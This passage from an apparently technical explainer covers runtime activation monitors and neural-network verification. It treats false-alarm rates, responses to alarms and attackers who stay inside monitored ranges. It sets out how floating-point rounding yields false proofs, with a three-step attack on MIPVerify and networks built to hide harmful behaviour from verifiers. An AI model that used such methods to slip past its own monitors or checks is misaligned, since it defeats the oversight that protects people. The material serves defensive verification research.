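With two differences allowed, the monitor raises few alarms but misses five out of six errors. For a stop-sign monitor, allowing three differences reduced the alarm rate from 32.9% to 4.6%, and just over half of the remaining alarms corresponded to real errors.

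The tolerance also makes a proof harder. With 40 neurons and up to two differences, each stored pattern stands for 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns, and the solver has to cover them all. If a proof assumes one exact pattern, as many of the mined rules do, the monitor must accept only that pattern.

### Can a monitor be proved not to overreact?

Small changes in lighting can push a neuron just outside its range and trigger an alarm. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses verification methods to prevent such alarms. For each training input, the method computes bounds on every monitored neuron for all changes to that input up to a limit Δ, and widens the monitored set to include those bounds. For example, if the two-neuron network has the training input (0.5, 0) and Δ is 0.1, then x1 + x2 can vary from 0.3 to 0.7, and the monitor must allow this whole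 range for z1. An on/off monitor accepts either state for a neuron that could be on or off within the limit.

The resulting guarantee is that no input within Δ of a training input raises an alarm, but this doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects anything. On a laboratory race track, the change reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng writes that the detection rate for unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, stayed roughly the same, but gives no figures. Some of the monitors tested raised no false alarms but hardly ever raised any alarm.

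At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.62% means one false alarm every 16 seconds on average, and 0.125% means one every 80 seconds. Even at the lower rate, a car that reacted to every alarm would brake or hand over control far too often. A wider set also gives the solver more vectors to rule out, so an engineer who adds this kind of robustness has to repeat the proof with the new set.

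### What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm means the proof doesn't apply to the current input. The network's output may still be correct, but using it requires a separate justification. Henzinger and colleagues replace the classification with "do not know". Cheng suggests reduced functions or cautious manoeuvres, and a car with several sensors could briefly give the camera less weight. The proof doesn't cover any of these responses, so they need their own safety case.

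At ten images per second, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres between images. Waiting for three alarms in a row would filter out many isolated false alarms, but the car would travel another 6 metres before reacting.

Monitors for language models face a similar trade-off. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests classifiers that read a model's activations during long tasks. It bases its thresholds on false alarms per session instead of per message, because one false alarm can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. These classifiers learn to recognise misuse and come with no proof. Both kinds of monitor can also go out of date when the model changes, a problem mentioned in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). A box of training ranges and the proof both belong to one version of the network.

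### Can an attacker stay inside the monitored range?

An attacker who knows the ranges can search for harmful inputs that stay within them. For example, the input (0.5, -0.5) lowers y to -1 without leaving the box. The proof still applies to such inputs because it covers every vector in the box, so in exact arithmetic y can't fall below -1.

This protection is an important advantage of combining a monitor with a proof, because a box monitor alone does not provide it. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a vector inside the box may still come from an unfamiliar object.

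An attacker can still look for harmful behaviour that the proof doesn't cover. For the Audi network, they could search for an image of a right-hand bend whose features the classifier doesn't recognise as a bend, or one that makes the network suggest driving straight ahead, which Cheng and colleagues could not rule out. They could also trigger alarms deliberately to force the car into its fallback mode. The experiments with boxes and robust monitors used unfamiliar classes and unusual track conditions, so they don't show how hard any of these attacks would be.

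### Rounding can break a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verifier that ignores rounding can give false guarantees. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, in three steps:

1. They darkened a natural image until the verifier only just declared it robust.
2. They asked the verifier for the allowed variation that came closest to changing the label.
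3. They added tiny random changes to this variation until rounding errors changed the label.

They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network operations, for 320 cases in total. They found an image that the verifier had ruled out in 82 of them. The rate was highest, at 32 of 64, for an implementation that trades accuracy for speed. The images they started from were deliberately borderline, so these figures aren't an estimate of how often an ordinary proof is wrong.

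An incomplete verifier's loose bounds leave a margin that gives it some accidental protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the borderline versions. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false proof when they designed the network themselves.

More recent work supports both halves of this finding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that bounds how quickly a network's scores can change as its input changes. On three normally trained image networks, a search at the usual sizes of input change found no test image whose certificate could be refuted by rounding. Murray then added a bias of at least a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this leaves the scores almost unchanged, but it greatly magnifies rounding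 errors. The altered digit network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. For an altered network that classifies colour photographs, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

Like the doubling example, Murray's alteration changes the hidden values while keeping the function the same or nearly the same. Here the hidden values matter even to someone who cares only about the output.

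Murray also presents a certifier that accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per input. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and on most of the networks it certified nearly as many images as before. The method covers networks built from weighted sums and simple functions that computers evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, but it doesn't cover softmax, so it can't yet be used for attention.

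### Rounding at the threshold

A hidden-layer assumption adds another place where rounding matters. For the input (1, -0.000000015) in the two-neuron network, z1 is 0.999999985 in exact arithmetic, so a proof that assumes z1 ≥ 1 doesn't cover this input. In float32, z1 rounds to 1, so a monitor that checks z1 ≥ 1 accepts the input even though the proof doesn't cover it. This does no harm here, because the rounded output is 0, but it could in a larger network.

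The remedy is to make the monitor stricter than the proof. If the proof assumes only z1 ≥ 0.999 and the monitor requires z1 ≥ 1, the difference allows for rounding errors of up to 0.001 in z1. The claim weakens slightly, to y ≥ -0.002. A box monitor can work the same way if the proof covers the widened box and the monitor uses the original ranges. Rounding in the layers after the monitored one needs a separate margin.

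### Which computation does the proof describe?

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't guarantee that a proof holds for the deployed network, because that network still rounds. The network's output can also depend on the order of operations. In float32, 16,777,216 + 1 - 16,777,216 equals 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction comes first. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks with harmful behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it.

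In VNN-LIB 2.0, a solver may ignore rounding only if the query uses the type `real`, so the choice of arithmetic is visible in the query. Roy and colleagues hope that this will ease a gradual move to sound floating-point verification. But even the type `float32` doesn't fix the order in which a processor adds numbers. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

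Jia and Rinard also suggest changing the network so that the order of additions no longer matters. If every activation is a multiple of one fixed step and every weight a multiple of another, each exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the rounding error is less than half of that product, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple gives the exact value on any hardware. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same hidden values. The changed network is coarser and needs its own accuracy tests and proofs.
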